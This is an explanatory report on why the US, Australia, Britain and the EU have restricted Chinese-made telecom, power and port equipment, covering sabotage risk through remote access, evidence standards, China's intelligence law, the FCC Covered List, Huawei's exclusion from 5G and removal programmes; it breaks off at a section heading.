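# Western security actions against Chinese-made network, power and port equipment

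## How connected equipment can be used for sabotage, and how governments judge suppliers

Since 2018 the United States and a number of its allies have restricted Chinese-made equipment in mobile phone networks, container ports and electricity systems. The equipment mostly works well and often costs less than the alternatives. These governments object to it because much of it stays connected to its maker after delivery, and the maker, or the Chinese state acting through the maker, might use that connection for espionage or sabotage. Sabotage means deliberately disabling or damaging the equipment, perhaps timed to coincide with a military crisis.

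In public debate, people often confuse these two fears. They also confuse three different findings: that someone could interfere with a device, that someone planted hidden hardware in it, and that someone has used it to do damage. Most disputes over Chinese equipment are about which of these the evidence supports.

### Remote access and its abuses

Remote access is a connection that lets a maker or service firm monitor, update or control equipment from elsewhere. Buyers usually want it. A technician at the factory can read the fault codes of a crane on another continent, so the port doesn't have to wait a week for a visit. A company that guarantees a battery for ten years wants its temperature and charging records, because a warranty claim may depend on how the owner treated it. The maker can usually also update a device's firmware, the built-in software that runs it. For example, an inverter,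 which turns direct current from solar panels or batteries into alternating current for the grid, may need new settings when grid rules change. Sending engineers to a hundred thousand rooftops is impractical, so the maker sends a file over the internet.

The connection a maker uses to update equipment can also be used to disable it. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and reportedly got it as far as Chechnya before discovering that someone had locked it remotely. Intruders can use such connections too. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers broke into the management network of Viasat, an American satellite operator, and sent customers' modems commands that overwrote their memory. Tens of thousands of modems stopped working, and the German manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, though the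 turbines kept running. Both cases are examples of abuse of the declared channel, in which a harmful command or update arrives through a connection the owner agreed to, whether it comes from the maker, a government pressuring the maker, or someone who stole the maker's passwords.

Attackers could also use an undocumented communication module, which is a modem, radio or similar part that can send or receive data but is not listed in the product documents or the contract. Any device may also contain an ordinary software flaw that anyone who finds it can exploit. Such flaws have little to do with the maker's nationality. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) recounts that when the US government moved against foreign-made home routers in 2026, its finding cited the Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon attacks, hacking campaigns that Washington attributes to China.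 Yet most of the routers that the Volt Typhoon hackers hijacked were old models from the American brands Cisco and Netgear that no longer received security updates. Chinese-made equipment does carry an extra risk that the state will learn of a flaw before customers have a fix, because Chinese rules have required makers since September 2021 to report newly discovered flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours.

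A firewall can prevent some remote access to equipment. It sits between a site's network and the internet and passes or blocks traffic according to rules the operator sets. If an inverter reaches its maker's server through the site network, the operator can block that server or allow the connection only during supervised maintenance. A cellular modem inside the inverter's cabinet bypasses the firewall because its traffic goes by radio to a phone mast, so that traffic does not appear in the firewall's logs. The operator may still find the modem by opening the cabinet or scanning for radio signals. A modem with no connection to the control electronics can do little harm.

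Blocking the declared channel also stops the device from receiving updates, which leaves it more exposed to ordinary flaws. If the operator keeps the channel open, the firewall cannot distinguish a repair from an attack, because both arrive as encrypted files from the expected address.

### The ladder of evidence

Claims about Chinese equipment differ greatly in what they would prove if true. They can be sorted into four ascending levels: capability, undocumented capability, malicious design and actual use.

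Capability means that someone outside could interfere with the device. Nearly every connected product has this capability, wherever it comes from, so demonstrating it reveals little about a particular maker. Undocumented capability means that the device has a means of communication or control that its documentation omits. The claims about modems on port cranes and radios inside solar inverters belong in this category, at least where the documentation did omit them. Undocumented capability is more worrying because owners cannot secure a connection they don't know about, but it can also have ordinary explanations. A factory may use one circuit board in several models and leave unneeded parts on it, the manual may be out of date, or someone in the purchasing department may have ordered the part as an option and since left the company.

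To show malicious design, investigators need evidence of purpose, such as a concealed shutdown command in the firmware; a photograph of a modem is not enough. To show actual use, they need to establish that someone triggered the function, that the equipment failed as a result, and who was responsible. Both were present in September 2024, when pagers that Israeli intelligence had packed with explosives and sold to Hezbollah through front companies exploded across Lebanon. The attack shows that a state would sabotage a supply chain, but it is not evidence about any Chinese product.

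A means of sabotage is most useful if it stays secret until it is used, so the absence of known incidents is less reassuring than it would be for an ordinary defect such as faulty brakes. But the same reasoning applies to any connected device from any rival country, so it is not evidence against a particular device or country.

Inspecting equipment does not rule out sabotage. A laboratory could account for every chip in an inverter, study the firmware and find nothing wrong, and the maker could still add a shutdown function in an update a month later. Digital signatures do not prevent this, because they prove that the file came from the maker, which is the party under suspicion. The operator could hold back each update until the laboratory has checked it, but known security flaws would stay unpatched in the meantime. The laboratory could also miss code that lies dormant until a set date,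 and the sample it tests may differ from the units in the field.

This is why governments have moved from testing products towards judging companies. A high-risk supplier is one that a government judges to be open to pressure from a foreign state, regardless of its products' test results. Huawei, the telecom equipment maker, was the first large case.

### Could Beijing compel a company to help?

The legal argument starts from Article 7 of the *PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017). In one English translation, it says every organization and citizen must "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work" as the law provides, and must keep that work secret. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request such help. *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, an analysis published on the website of WITA, a Washington trade association, lists very broad purposes that intelligence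 work may serve, including regime security, territorial integrity and economic development. It adds that the authorities can detain or punish people who "obstruct" the work, and that the law does not distinguish obstructing from failing to help. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* says the law partly codifies existing practice and obliges citizens to cooperate. Western governments that act on this reading conclude that a Chinese company could not refuse a request or warn its customers about it.

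Chinese officials say their critics quote the National Intelligence Law selectively. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organizations, and Article 7 calls for help "in accordance with the law". Li Keqiang, then premier, told reporters in March 2019 that China had not asked companies to spy on other countries and would not do so. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said he would refuse such a request. In 2018, Huawei had given American regulators an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that no Chinese law empowers the government to order a manufacturer to plant a backdoor. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, thought this missed the point, which is whether a company could resist in practice, in a system where courts do not restrain the security services. Beijing also notes, correctly,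 that American law can compel companies to hand over data.

China's 2017 National Intelligence Law is weaker evidence of compelled sabotage than of compelled espionage. According to WITA, Articles 2 to 4 define intelligence work as collecting information. Nothing in that definition plainly obliges an inverter maker to black out a foreign city. The case for compelled sabotage therefore rests mainly on the Communist Party's practical power over companies, which existed before the law and would continue if it were repealed. Quoting Article 7 or commissioning a legal opinion can do little to settle that argument, which also applies to any Western manufacturer with engineers and factories in China.

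### The Covered List

The United States has several legal tools for acting on such judgments, and the most used in 2026 belonged to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecom regulator. Most devices with digital circuitry emit some radio energy, so they need the commission's authorization before anyone may import or sell them. The commission uses this technical requirement for security by denying new authorizations to equipment on its Covered List. Under the U.S. Code, it must list communications equipment "based solely" on one or more of four kinds of finding: by an interagency body with security expertise, by the Commerce Department, by a national security agency, or by Congress in a 2019 defense act. The findings behind the recent listings are called National Security Determinations. The commission does not reassess whether the threat is real, and it must remove an entry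 if the agencies reverse the finding and no other finding supports it.

Goel, Inman and colleagues (2026) note in *Tip of the Spear*, a client guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, that an update usually follows the determination on the next business day. They add that challenging one is hard because the commission has argued that a company must go through an internal review before going to court.

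The evidence need not be strong, because the statute covers equipment that is "capable of" rerouting data, letting someone disrupt a network remotely, or otherwise posing an unacceptable risk. Evidence of capability is therefore enough. When the FCC (2026) listed foreign-produced inverters on July 28, the determination it quoted warned that weaknesses in them "could enable foreign firms to turn off the inverters". The listing did not require an allegation that anyone had planted anything. Three weeks later, the FCC (2026) adopted a definition that includes inverters that are only designed to accept a communication part, including one for a wired link.

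The early entries named companies, beginning in March 2021 with Huawei, ZTE and three makers of cameras and radios. Since December 2025 the commission has listed whole categories of equipment by place of production, covering drones, consumer routers, inverters and advanced robots. These entries apply to every foreign country, though Morrison Foerster calls China the widely understood target. A product is exempt if it qualifies as domestic, which currently generally means that it is made in the US and that domestic parts account for more than 65% of its component cost. It can also be exempted by a Conditional Approval from the Department of War (the former Department of Defense) or, for most categories, the Department of Homeland Security. The president of the Technology Policy Institute (2026), a think tank, argued that the router listing was less narrowly aimed than the commission's handling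 of Huawei and ZTE between 2019 and 2022, and less likely to survive a lawsuit.

A listing does not by itself stop anyone from using equipment they own or selling models the commission has already authorized. The commission has been restricting such sales. On June 26, 2026, it barred further imports of older, previously approved models from listed companies, which FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026) describes as closing a loophole. The import ban covers equipment listed in 2024 or earlier, according to Goel and colleagues. In July the FCC (2026) extended the ban on new authorizations to devices that contain "logic bearing" parts from listed companies. By October it had listed two unnamed devices because of a chip from a Huawei subsidiary, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*.

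Restrictions are harder to apply to equipment that is already installed. Under commission rules, some software changes to an authorized device need permission, and a listing takes that permission away. So on the day it listed inverters, the commission also waived the rule for updates that protect consumers from harm. Without the waiver, known flaws would have gone unrepaired, but it also lets makers keep sending firmware to installed inverters through the same channel described as a risk in the determination.

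### Commerce Department reviews and emergency powers

The Commerce Department has a slower tool that in theory suits the sabotage problem better. An executive order of May 2019 lets it prohibit or set conditions on dealings in information and communications technology from suppliers under the jurisdiction of "foreign adversaries", which include China. One of the tests is an "undue risk of sabotage". The Federal Register's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024) describes the process. The department opens a review on its own initiative or on another agency's referral, then issues an initial determination. The company may respond or negotiate safeguards, and the department consults other agencies before it decides. Because its definition of a transaction includes software updates and repairs, the department can in principle cut a maker's link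 to equipment already in service, which a Covered List entry does not do.

The Commerce Department has used its review authority sparingly. When it issued the final version of its procedures in December 2024, it had applied the authority to the products of only one entity, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues Final Rule on ICTS Supply Chain Review Procedures*. A rule on connected vehicles followed. In January 2026 the administration pushed out two key officials from the office that runs the reviews, which Sherman (2026), in *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy*, counts as a serious loss. The next month, The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs* reported that the administration had shelved several measures ahead of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents, including a ban on TP-Link routers and limits on Chinese equipment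 for US data centers. Less than six weeks later, the FCC added all foreign-made consumer routers to its Covered List. Morgan Lewis, in *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026), interprets this as the Covered List taking over from the Commerce process. A listing that does not mention China may have been easier to reconcile with a trade truce, though that is a guess about motive.

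The Commerce reviews rest on a more general law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. After declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" foreign threat, the president can investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions in any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The law applies whether or not equipment emits radio signals, so it can cover a transformer as easily as a router. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), which is Executive Order 14421 of August 26, applies the law to the power stations, substations and high-voltage lines that feed local distribution networks. The order prohibits a purchase only once the Secretary of Energy has made the required finding of risk. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that after such a finding the Energy Department may also tell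 owners to monitor, isolate, disconnect or remove equipment they have already installed. The department must consider reliability and continuity of service when it does so, and a utility with no spare transformer will have a good argument for keeping the one it has.

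## The exclusion of Huawei from 5G networks in Australia, the United States and Britain

By 2018 Huawei, a private company based in Shenzhen, was the world's largest maker of mobile network equipment and was preparing to supply fifth-generation (5G) equipment to much of the world. Within two years Australia, the United States and Britain had all acted against it. None acted because inspectors had found a hidden shutdown command. Australian officials concluded that no technical safeguard could contain a hostile supplier, while British officials thought their safeguards could. Britain spent a decade inspecting Huawei's code, until American sanctions changed the equipment its inspectors would have to assess. American suspicion of Huawei was older, and a congressional committee had set it out publicly in 2012.

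### The 2012 congressional report

The House Intelligence Committee spent 11 months investigating Huawei and ZTE, a smaller Chinese rival. In October 2012 it advised American companies not to buy from either, according to Out-Law's *Chinese telecoms firms pose national security risk, US intelligence committee claims*. It complained mostly that the companies had not properly answered questions, such as how they dealt with the Chinese government and what the Communist Party committee inside Huawei did. The committee did not take equipment apart, and wrote that it lacked the expertise to review particular products. It said American companies had noticed "odd or alerting incidents" with Huawei or ZTE equipment but gave no details in public, and put further material in a classified annex.

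Huawei replied that the committee had "failed to provide clear information or evidence" for its concerns, which was a fair description of the public text. Days later, Reuters reported that a separate review ordered by the White House had found no clear evidence that Huawei had spied for China, though the reviewers considered its equipment risky because hackers could exploit its flaws. The committee's advice had no legal force, but the largest American carriers mostly avoided Huawei anyway. Dozens of small rural carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap, and the US government later paid them to remove it.

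### Australia's decision of August 2018

Australia excluded Huawei from its national broadband network in 2012 and from 5G on August 23, 2018. Ministers named neither Huawei nor China in the 2018 announcement, the Australian Government's *Government Provides 5G Security Guidance to Australian Carriers* (2018). Formally, they were explaining a law, due to take effect that September, that requires carriers to protect their networks from unauthorised access and interference. They said a carrier might fail in that duty if a foreign government was likely to give the carrier's vendors "extrajudicial directions" that conflicted with Australian law. Such directions are orders given outside the courts, so a company has little chance of contesting them.

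Huawei announced on Twitter that the Australian government had banned it and ZTE from supplying 5G technology. Engadget (2018), citing the Financial Times, reported that Australia was the first country to bar its carriers outright from using the companies' 5G equipment. The American ban at that point covered only the government and its contractors.

Engineers divide a mobile network into a core, which checks who a subscriber is, routes calls and data and handles billing, and an edge, which is mainly the radios on masts. In earlier generations, a carrier could buy radios from a supplier it did not trust and keep that supplier out of the core. The ministers' technical argument was that 5G would gradually erase this division, because its designers intended sensitive functions to move towards the edge. The main reason for the move is that a vehicle or a surgical robot can't wait for its data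 to travel to a distant computer and back, so carriers process the data near the mast. Someone who controlled equipment at the edge might then reach functions that used to sit behind the core's defences.

The Australian government was worried about disruption as well as spying. It expected electricity and water systems to depend on 5G, and warned that an attack through the edge of the network could stop it from working. It had found "no combination of technical security controls" that reduced the risk enough. Simeon Gilding, a former senior official at the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, later wrote that its staff had drawn up pages of countermeasures but found no set that would stop a state with access through the supplier. The agency has not published that work, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion.

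Huawei said it had safely delivered wireless equipment in Australia for close to 15 years. Its Australian arm denied that Beijing controlled it and called the decision "unfair", DW reported. A clean record did not address Australia's concern, which was what Beijing might order the company to do in future. Nothing else Huawei could have offered would have addressed it either, because the objection was to where a supplier has its headquarters, however well it builds its equipment.

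### What British inspectors found

Britain had been managing the same risk longer, since Huawei began supplying the country's fixed-line networks in the mid-2000s. In November 2010 the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the government. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed the security clearance required of British intelligence officers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, directed their work. An oversight board chaired by the NCSC's chief executive, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, reported each year to the national security adviser.

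The most damaging of these reports was the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, which covers 2018. The centre's 38 staff received Huawei's source code and built copies of British operators' networks to test the equipment. They examined 39 products that year, up from 27 in 2017, and aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. They reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the operators. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters and had no major concerns.

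Inspecting source code is useful only if the network runs software built from that code. A compiler translates source code into a binary, a file of machine instructions that the equipment can run. A maker could show inspectors clean source code but ship a binary built from something else. To detect this, inspectors compile the source code themselves and compare the result with the maker's binary. The two need not match in every byte, but the inspectors must be able to explain any difference. The board calls this binary equivalence.

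The centre could not produce repeatable builds at any useful scale. Huawei supplied four products for a trial. The inspectors managed a repeatable build of one, a piece of broadband equipment, but no British operator could deploy that version because it depended on other software the operators did not have. Work on the other three was unfinished or had not begun. The cause was Huawei's untidy build process. Its virtual machines still held leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its outdated tools could produce different output from the same input. The NCSC concluded that it could not be confident that the code the inspectors had read was the code running in British networks.

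The code itself was poor. The inspectors compared two major versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station, the second of which was supposed to include all the company's improvements. The older version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions, along with 304 partial copies. The newer one had only six full copies but still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. On one circuit board that handled traffic from untrusted sources, about 11% of direct calls to one family of memory-copying functions, and 22% of those to another, used unsafe variants. Huawei's own coding rules forbade these variants, which can write past the space set aside for the data, a well-known way for an attacker to take over a machine. In places, Huawei's programmers had redefined the name of a safe function so that it ran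 the unsafe one, and the oversight board thought some of them might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

The board warned that an attacker who knew of these flaws and could reach the equipment might in some cases stop the network from operating correctly, although the way British operators had arranged their networks made that harder. The finding concerns what any competent attacker could do. The NCSC said it "does not believe that the defects identified are a result of Chinese state interference".

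Huawei (2019) replied four days after publication that the report confirmed its equipment had no backdoors, but the report did not establish that. Inspectors can't rule out a backdoor in the shipped binary if they can't match it to the source code, and the NCSC's statement covered only identified defects. More convincingly, Huawei pointed out that no other vendor had submitted its code to such scrutiny, so nobody could say whether its rivals' code was better. It also cited the December 2018 failure of another vendor's equipment, which cut off O2's data services in Britain for almost a day and SoftBank's network in Japan for five hours. An expired software certificate in equipment from Sweden's Ericsson caused that failure.

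Huawei accepted the criticism of its engineering and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on changing how it wrote software. The HCSEC Oversight Board called this an initial budget for activities the company had not yet specified, and noted that Huawei had rejected many of the same findings when the centre first raised them in 2016. Two years later, Huawei had fixed some specific faults but had not raised the overall quality of its software to the standard the NCSC expected, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). The government has since closed the board and replaced it with what it calls "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. No public reports comparable to the board's annual reports have so far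 come from the new arrangements.

### American measures in 2019 and 2020

In the United States, Congress acted first, through the defense act that President Trump signed in August 2018. From August 2019, the act barred federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment, and from August 2020 it barred them from contracting with companies that used such equipment. Huawei sued in Texas, arguing that Congress had punished it without a trial. A federal judge dismissed the case in February 2020.

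In November 2019 the FCC voted to stop carriers from spending federal subsidies on equipment from companies it judged a threat to national security. The subsidies come to more than $8 billion a year and pay for phone and internet service in rural and poor areas, so the rule affected the small carriers that had bought from Huawei. The commission formally judged Huawei and ZTE to be such threats in June 2020. Huawei argued that the commission had no evidence against it and no authority to judge national security. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2021.

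In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which meant that companies needed a licence to export American technology to it. The department's stated reason was alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran, not the safety of Huawei's equipment. According to the NCSC's analysis of the sanctions on Huawei, the listing did limited harm because in most cases it applied only to products with more than 25% American content, and because Huawei had stockpiled parts while it redesigned products around chips from its own subsidiary, HiSilicon.

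The department closed that route on May 15, 2020. The new rule required chip factories anywhere in the world to have an American licence to supply Huawei with chips Huawei had designed, if the factory or the designers had used controlled American tools. Almost all of them used such tools. The rule had no minimum threshold and applied to existing designs as well as new ones.

### Britain's cap and its reversal

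Between these two American measures, Britain decided to let Huawei stay in a limited role. In advice first published on January 28, the NCSC (2020) explained why it considered the company a high-risk supplier. Huawei had a large share of the British market, its engineering was poor, and China could order it under the 2017 intelligence law to act against Britain. The NCSC also assessed that the Chinese state had carried out cyber attacks on Britain and would continue to do so.

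Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised operators to keep high-risk suppliers out of the core of the network, away from certain sensitive sites, and out of networks that served government or safety systems. Elsewhere in 5G, these suppliers could provide at most 35% of each type of equipment. In the radio network, they could carry no more than 35% of expected traffic and supply no more than 35% of base station sites. An operator could use only one high-risk supplier in a network, and only under a safeguard plan that the NCSC had designed. Huawei was the only company with such a plan.

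Britain capped Huawei's share of its networks so that a hostile supplier could not disable most of a network. It chose a cap over a complete ban because a ban would have left operators with only two large suppliers, Ericsson and Nokia. A fault in either could then have brought down a larger part of the country's service, as the O2 failure had suggested.

Britain answered the Australian argument by defining the core by what equipment does, regardless of where it is. The NCSC's list of functions barred to high-risk suppliers includes the one that forwards users' data in a 5G network, which is one of those that carriers want to move closer to the mast. If operators apply the list strictly, that function stays off limits to those suppliers even when it moves outwards. The Australians doubted that anyone could police such a boundary once so much of the network ran as software on shared computers.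 The British policy lasted less than six months, too short a time to settle the disagreement in practice.

On July 14, 2020, following the new American rule, the British government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and ordered all Huawei equipment out of 5G networks by the end of 2027 (UK government, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, 2020). The NCSC had considered how Huawei might respond to losing its usual chips. Huawei could break American export law, which it said it would not do and Britain would not accept. It could redesign its products around general-purpose chips from other companies, but this was risky given its record in software, and the United States could block it by tightening the rule again. Or it could rebuild the chip industry's tools without American technology, which the NCSC thought would normally take decades. Nobody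 expected the United States to relent, which was the only other possibility.

In either of the workable cases, the inspectors would face unfamiliar products, some built in a hurry with tools nobody outside Huawei had tested. The rule might also have prevented Huawei from sending designs and binaries to the evaluation centre in Banbury, because the centre belonged to a company on the Entity List. In January the NCSC had said it could manage the risk. It now said it could not do so for equipment made after the sanctions, though it still supported the use of equipment already installed.

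The technical argument is coherent, but Boris Johnson's government was also under heavy political pressure. The Trump administration had threatened to share less intelligence with Britain, and in March 2020 a revolt by Conservative members had cut the government's majority to 24 in a vote on Huawei. Days after the ban, the Observer reported that British officials had privately told Huawei that geopolitics had played a part. The two explanations are compatible, since the American rule both worsened the technical problem and showed how determined Washington was. The ban is poor evidence that anyone had found something new in Huawei's equipment, and the government would hardly have let that equipment run for another seven years if it had expected sabotage soon.

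Huawei UK spokesperson Ed Brewster called the ban "bad news for anyone in the UK with a mobile phone" and said it would push up bills and leave Britain in the "digital slow lane" (Telecoms Tech News, 2020).

### Removal from British networks

Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told Parliament that the July decision would delay 5G by a year. *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost* (Johnston, 2020) reports that, together with the January restrictions, the decision could delay 5G by three years and cost £2 billion. BT, the former state monopoly, put its bill at £500 million, according to City AM's *BT boss says Huawei ban cost firm £500m*. BT first gave that figure in January 2020 as the cost of meeting the 35% cap, and said in July that it would also cover the full ban, so most of BT's expense came from the cap. The order does not cover 2G, 3G and 4G equipment, but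 early 5G radios work with the 4G equipment on the same mast, usually from the same supplier, so operators often have to replace both.

Britain's ban became legally binding only in October 2022, when ministers sent directions to 35 operators. Operators had to remove Huawei equipment from sites significant to national security by January 2023 and from the core of their networks by the end of that year (UK government, *Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022). Ministers had originally set the core deadline for January 2023 but extended it because some operators said that rushing might cut off customers.

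BT missed even the later date. By then equipment from other makers handled more than 99% of its core traffic, including all 4G and 5G calls and data, according to ISPreview's *BT Miss Deadline to Remove All Huawei Kit from UK Core Network* (2024). BT said it was still on course to remove Huawei equipment from its masts by 2027, according to TechRadar's *BT reportedly misses deadline to ditch Huawei kit*.

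It is hard to tell from public information whether the whole industry will meet the 2027 deadline. In October 2024 a minister told Parliament that two of the direction's deadlines remained, at the end of 2025 and the end of 2027, according to Parallel Parliament's *Huawei* (2024). Asked in March 2026 which of the four big mobile operators had broken the direction, the telecom regulator, Ofcom, replied that it held no such list, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (2026). It said that it collects progress reports and passes them to the minister, who decides whether an operator has complied. It also warned that it might refuse future requests on national security grounds.

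Tarre (2026) writes in *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* that replacing Huawei equipment has taken longer than the industry expected. The article quotes one connectivity specialist who blames the replacement work for London's weak 5G, but operators there also struggle to find sites for masts and get permission to build on them.

### The American removal programme

The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, which President Trump signed in March 2020, created the Covered List and required the FCC to reimburse small carriers for removing and replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment. The FCC put both companies on the list in March 2021. In November 2022, as a later act of Congress required, it stopped authorizing their new telecom equipment for sale. Their equipment was still on masts, and it made up most of some rural carriers' networks.

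The carriers' early estimates were much too low. In September 2020 they had told the commission that replacement would cost about $1.8 billion. Congress provided $1.9 billion and raised the programme's size limit for carriers from 2 million customers to 10 million. By the time applications closed in early 2022, carriers had asked for $5.6 billion. The commission's staff found $4.98 billion of that justified and approved 126 applications, but the commission could pay only about 40% of the approved amounts.

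A carrier can't replace 40% of a network and switch off the rest without losing customers. Some carriers stopped after finishing part of the work, and some warned the commission that they might have to shut down service in areas no other carrier covered. The law required each carrier to finish within a year of its first payment, so the commission had to grant extensions repeatedly. Meanwhile, the Huawei equipment that Congress considered dangerous kept running, in some cases without new parts or updates.

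Congress supplied the missing $3.08 billion only in December 2024, as a Treasury loan that the commission is to repay by auctioning radio spectrum. The commission scheduled the auction to open in June 2026. The loan let it cover approved costs in full, but because the money came late, many carriers' deadlines ran into 2026, five years after Huawei went on the Covered List. The final cost to the government is about $5 billion, roughly twice the upper British estimate, even though the carriers involved serve a small share of Americans.

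### Public evidence of espionage and sabotage

No government has published evidence that Huawei, or the Chinese state acting through it, deliberately disabled a telecom network. The public allegations are about espionage or what the equipment could do, and nearly all of them rely on statements by officials whose evidence outsiders can't examine.

In February 2020 American officials told the Wall Street Journal that since at least 2009 Huawei had been able to secretly enter mobile networks through the interfaces that carriers provide for police wiretaps. Huawei denied this, and the officials did not say whether the company had ever used the access. In July 2022 CNN reported that an FBI investigation had found that Huawei equipment on masts near military bases in the Midwest could capture and disrupt restricted military communications, including those of the command that oversees American nuclear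 weapons. Such disruption would be sabotage, but the reported findings established only that the equipment could cause it, and it was unclear whether anyone had even intercepted data. Huawei said its equipment could not operate on the military's frequencies.

The most specific claim comes from Bloomberg, which reported in December 2021 that Australian intelligence officers had found malicious code in a Huawei software update at an Australian telecom company in 2012. According to the report, Chinese intelligence had installed the code through technicians who worked for Huawei, and the code recorded traffic, sent it to China and deleted itself after a few days. Bloomberg relied on former officials briefed on the case, most of them unnamed, and Huawei dismissed the report as speculation. Australia has published no technical evidence. If the account is accurate, the declared update channel was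 actually used for espionage, and the same update could have carried a command to shut the equipment down.

According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which the New York Times and Der Spiegel described in March 2014, the National Security Agency broke into the servers at Huawei's headquarters. The agency wanted to find links between the company and the Chinese military and to learn how to exploit Huawei equipment in countries that had bought it. The published documents do not establish that Huawei worked for Chinese intelligence. Huawei has cited the operation ever since as proof that the United States does what it accuses China of doing.

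## European Union rules on high-risk telecom suppliers

On January 29, 2020, a day after Britain announced its 35% cap on Huawei, the European Union published a set of recommendations known as the 5G Security Toolbox. The EU could only recommend because its treaties leave national security to each member state, and governments treated the choice of a 5G supplier as a national security matter. Six years later, Huawei equipment still ran much of the mobile network in several member states, including Germany, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a law to force its removal.

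### The 5G Security Toolbox

Officials from the member states and the Commission wrote the toolbox after jointly assessing 5G risks in 2019. It recommended that governments take powers over what operators buy, assess how vulnerable each supplier was to interference by a non-EU state, and restrict suppliers they considered high-risk. The restrictions could include exclusion from "key assets", which included the network core, the software that manages the network, and functions in the radio network, where Britain had just allowed Huawei a limited role. Operators were to avoid depending on a single supplier. Fortune (2020) reported that the EU also proposed stricter screening of foreign investment in 5G and possible anti-dumping duties on subsidised companies. The toolbox did not name any company or set a deadline for removing equipment.

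A government could therefore follow much of it and keep Huawei. Kara (2026), in *EU's Evolving Governance of High-Risk Telecom Technology*, contrasts Sweden, which in effect excluded certain suppliers from 5G by binding decision, with France, where operators need an authorisation that officials can refuse or grant for a limited time. Many other states relied mainly on non-binding guidance. In June 2023 the Commission counted 24 governments that had adopted or were preparing the necessary powers, but only 10 that had used them against a supplier. It also said that Huawei and ZTE posed "materially higher risks" than their competitors. Armangau reports in *Brussels pushes for stronger cybersecurity oversight of high-risk technology suppliers* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the European Parliament in December 2025 that high-risk suppliers were still present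 in critical parts of Europe's 5G networks.

The Commission sees two problems with uneven national rules. Weak rules in one country may expose its neighbours, since incidents spread across borders, and 27 different sets of rules divide the single market. The second problem also gives the Commission a legal basis to act. The EU can pass laws to keep the single market functioning but has no general power over national security, so the Commission had to present a law about Huawei as a single-market measure.

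### Germany's agreement with its operators

Germany is the hard case because it has so much Chinese equipment to remove. Strand Consult, a telecom consultancy, estimated in late 2022 that Huawei had supplied 59% of the equipment in Germany's 5G radio network. Germany and Spain are the two EU countries most exposed to Chinese technology suppliers, according to El Español's *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei mientras que España decide* (2026). A 2021 German law let the interior ministry ban critical components from untrustworthy makers, but the ministry was slow to use it. In September 2023 it proposed limiting Chinese equipment to 25% of the radio and transport networks (the transport network links the masts to the core). The operators and the digital ministry resisted.

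The two sides settled in July 2024. According to dasTECHNO's *Huawei-Verbot im 5G-Netz* (2026), the agreement requires Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica to remove Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G cores by the end of 2026, and to replace critical functions of the two vendors' management systems in the radio and transport networks by the end of 2029. The radios on the masts could largely stay.

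The first deadline required little change from operators, whose 5G cores already came mostly from other suppliers. The second matters more as a defence against sabotage because it covers the management system, which engineers use to configure and update thousands of base stations from one place. Whoever controls that software could switch off a large part of the network with one set of commands. Replacing it takes that ability away from Huawei, but the base stations would still run Huawei firmware and need Huawei's updates. The agreement therefore reduces Huawei's declared access to the network without ending it.

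German policy has since hardened. Chancellor Friedrich Merz, who took office in May 2025, has said that no Chinese components should go into German 6G networks. In early November 2026 Handelsblatt and Golem reported that the federal network agency, which regulates telecoms, planned to class every function of a 5G base station as critical. The components would then face stricter checks, and the interior ministry could prohibit particular makers. According to dasTECHNO, the agency's reasons are that base stations perform central security and control functions and that a failure could spread beyond one region. These claims about capability resemble what Australia said in 2018. The ministry spoke of a *Zeitenwende*, or turning point, in security policy, a word that entered German politics with Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and did not point to a discovery in Huawei's equipment.

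The plan is not final and has no date or official cost estimate. The agency itself reports that all the network operators consider it disproportionate. Deutsche Telekom warned that it would put service quality at risk, and Huawei objected to the blanket listing of base-station functions. An operator that bought Huawei radios after 2024, relying on the agreement, would have a fair complaint. But the toolbox had listed radio functions among the key assets since 2020, so the industry had notice that the question was still open.

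### From a designated country to a list of suppliers

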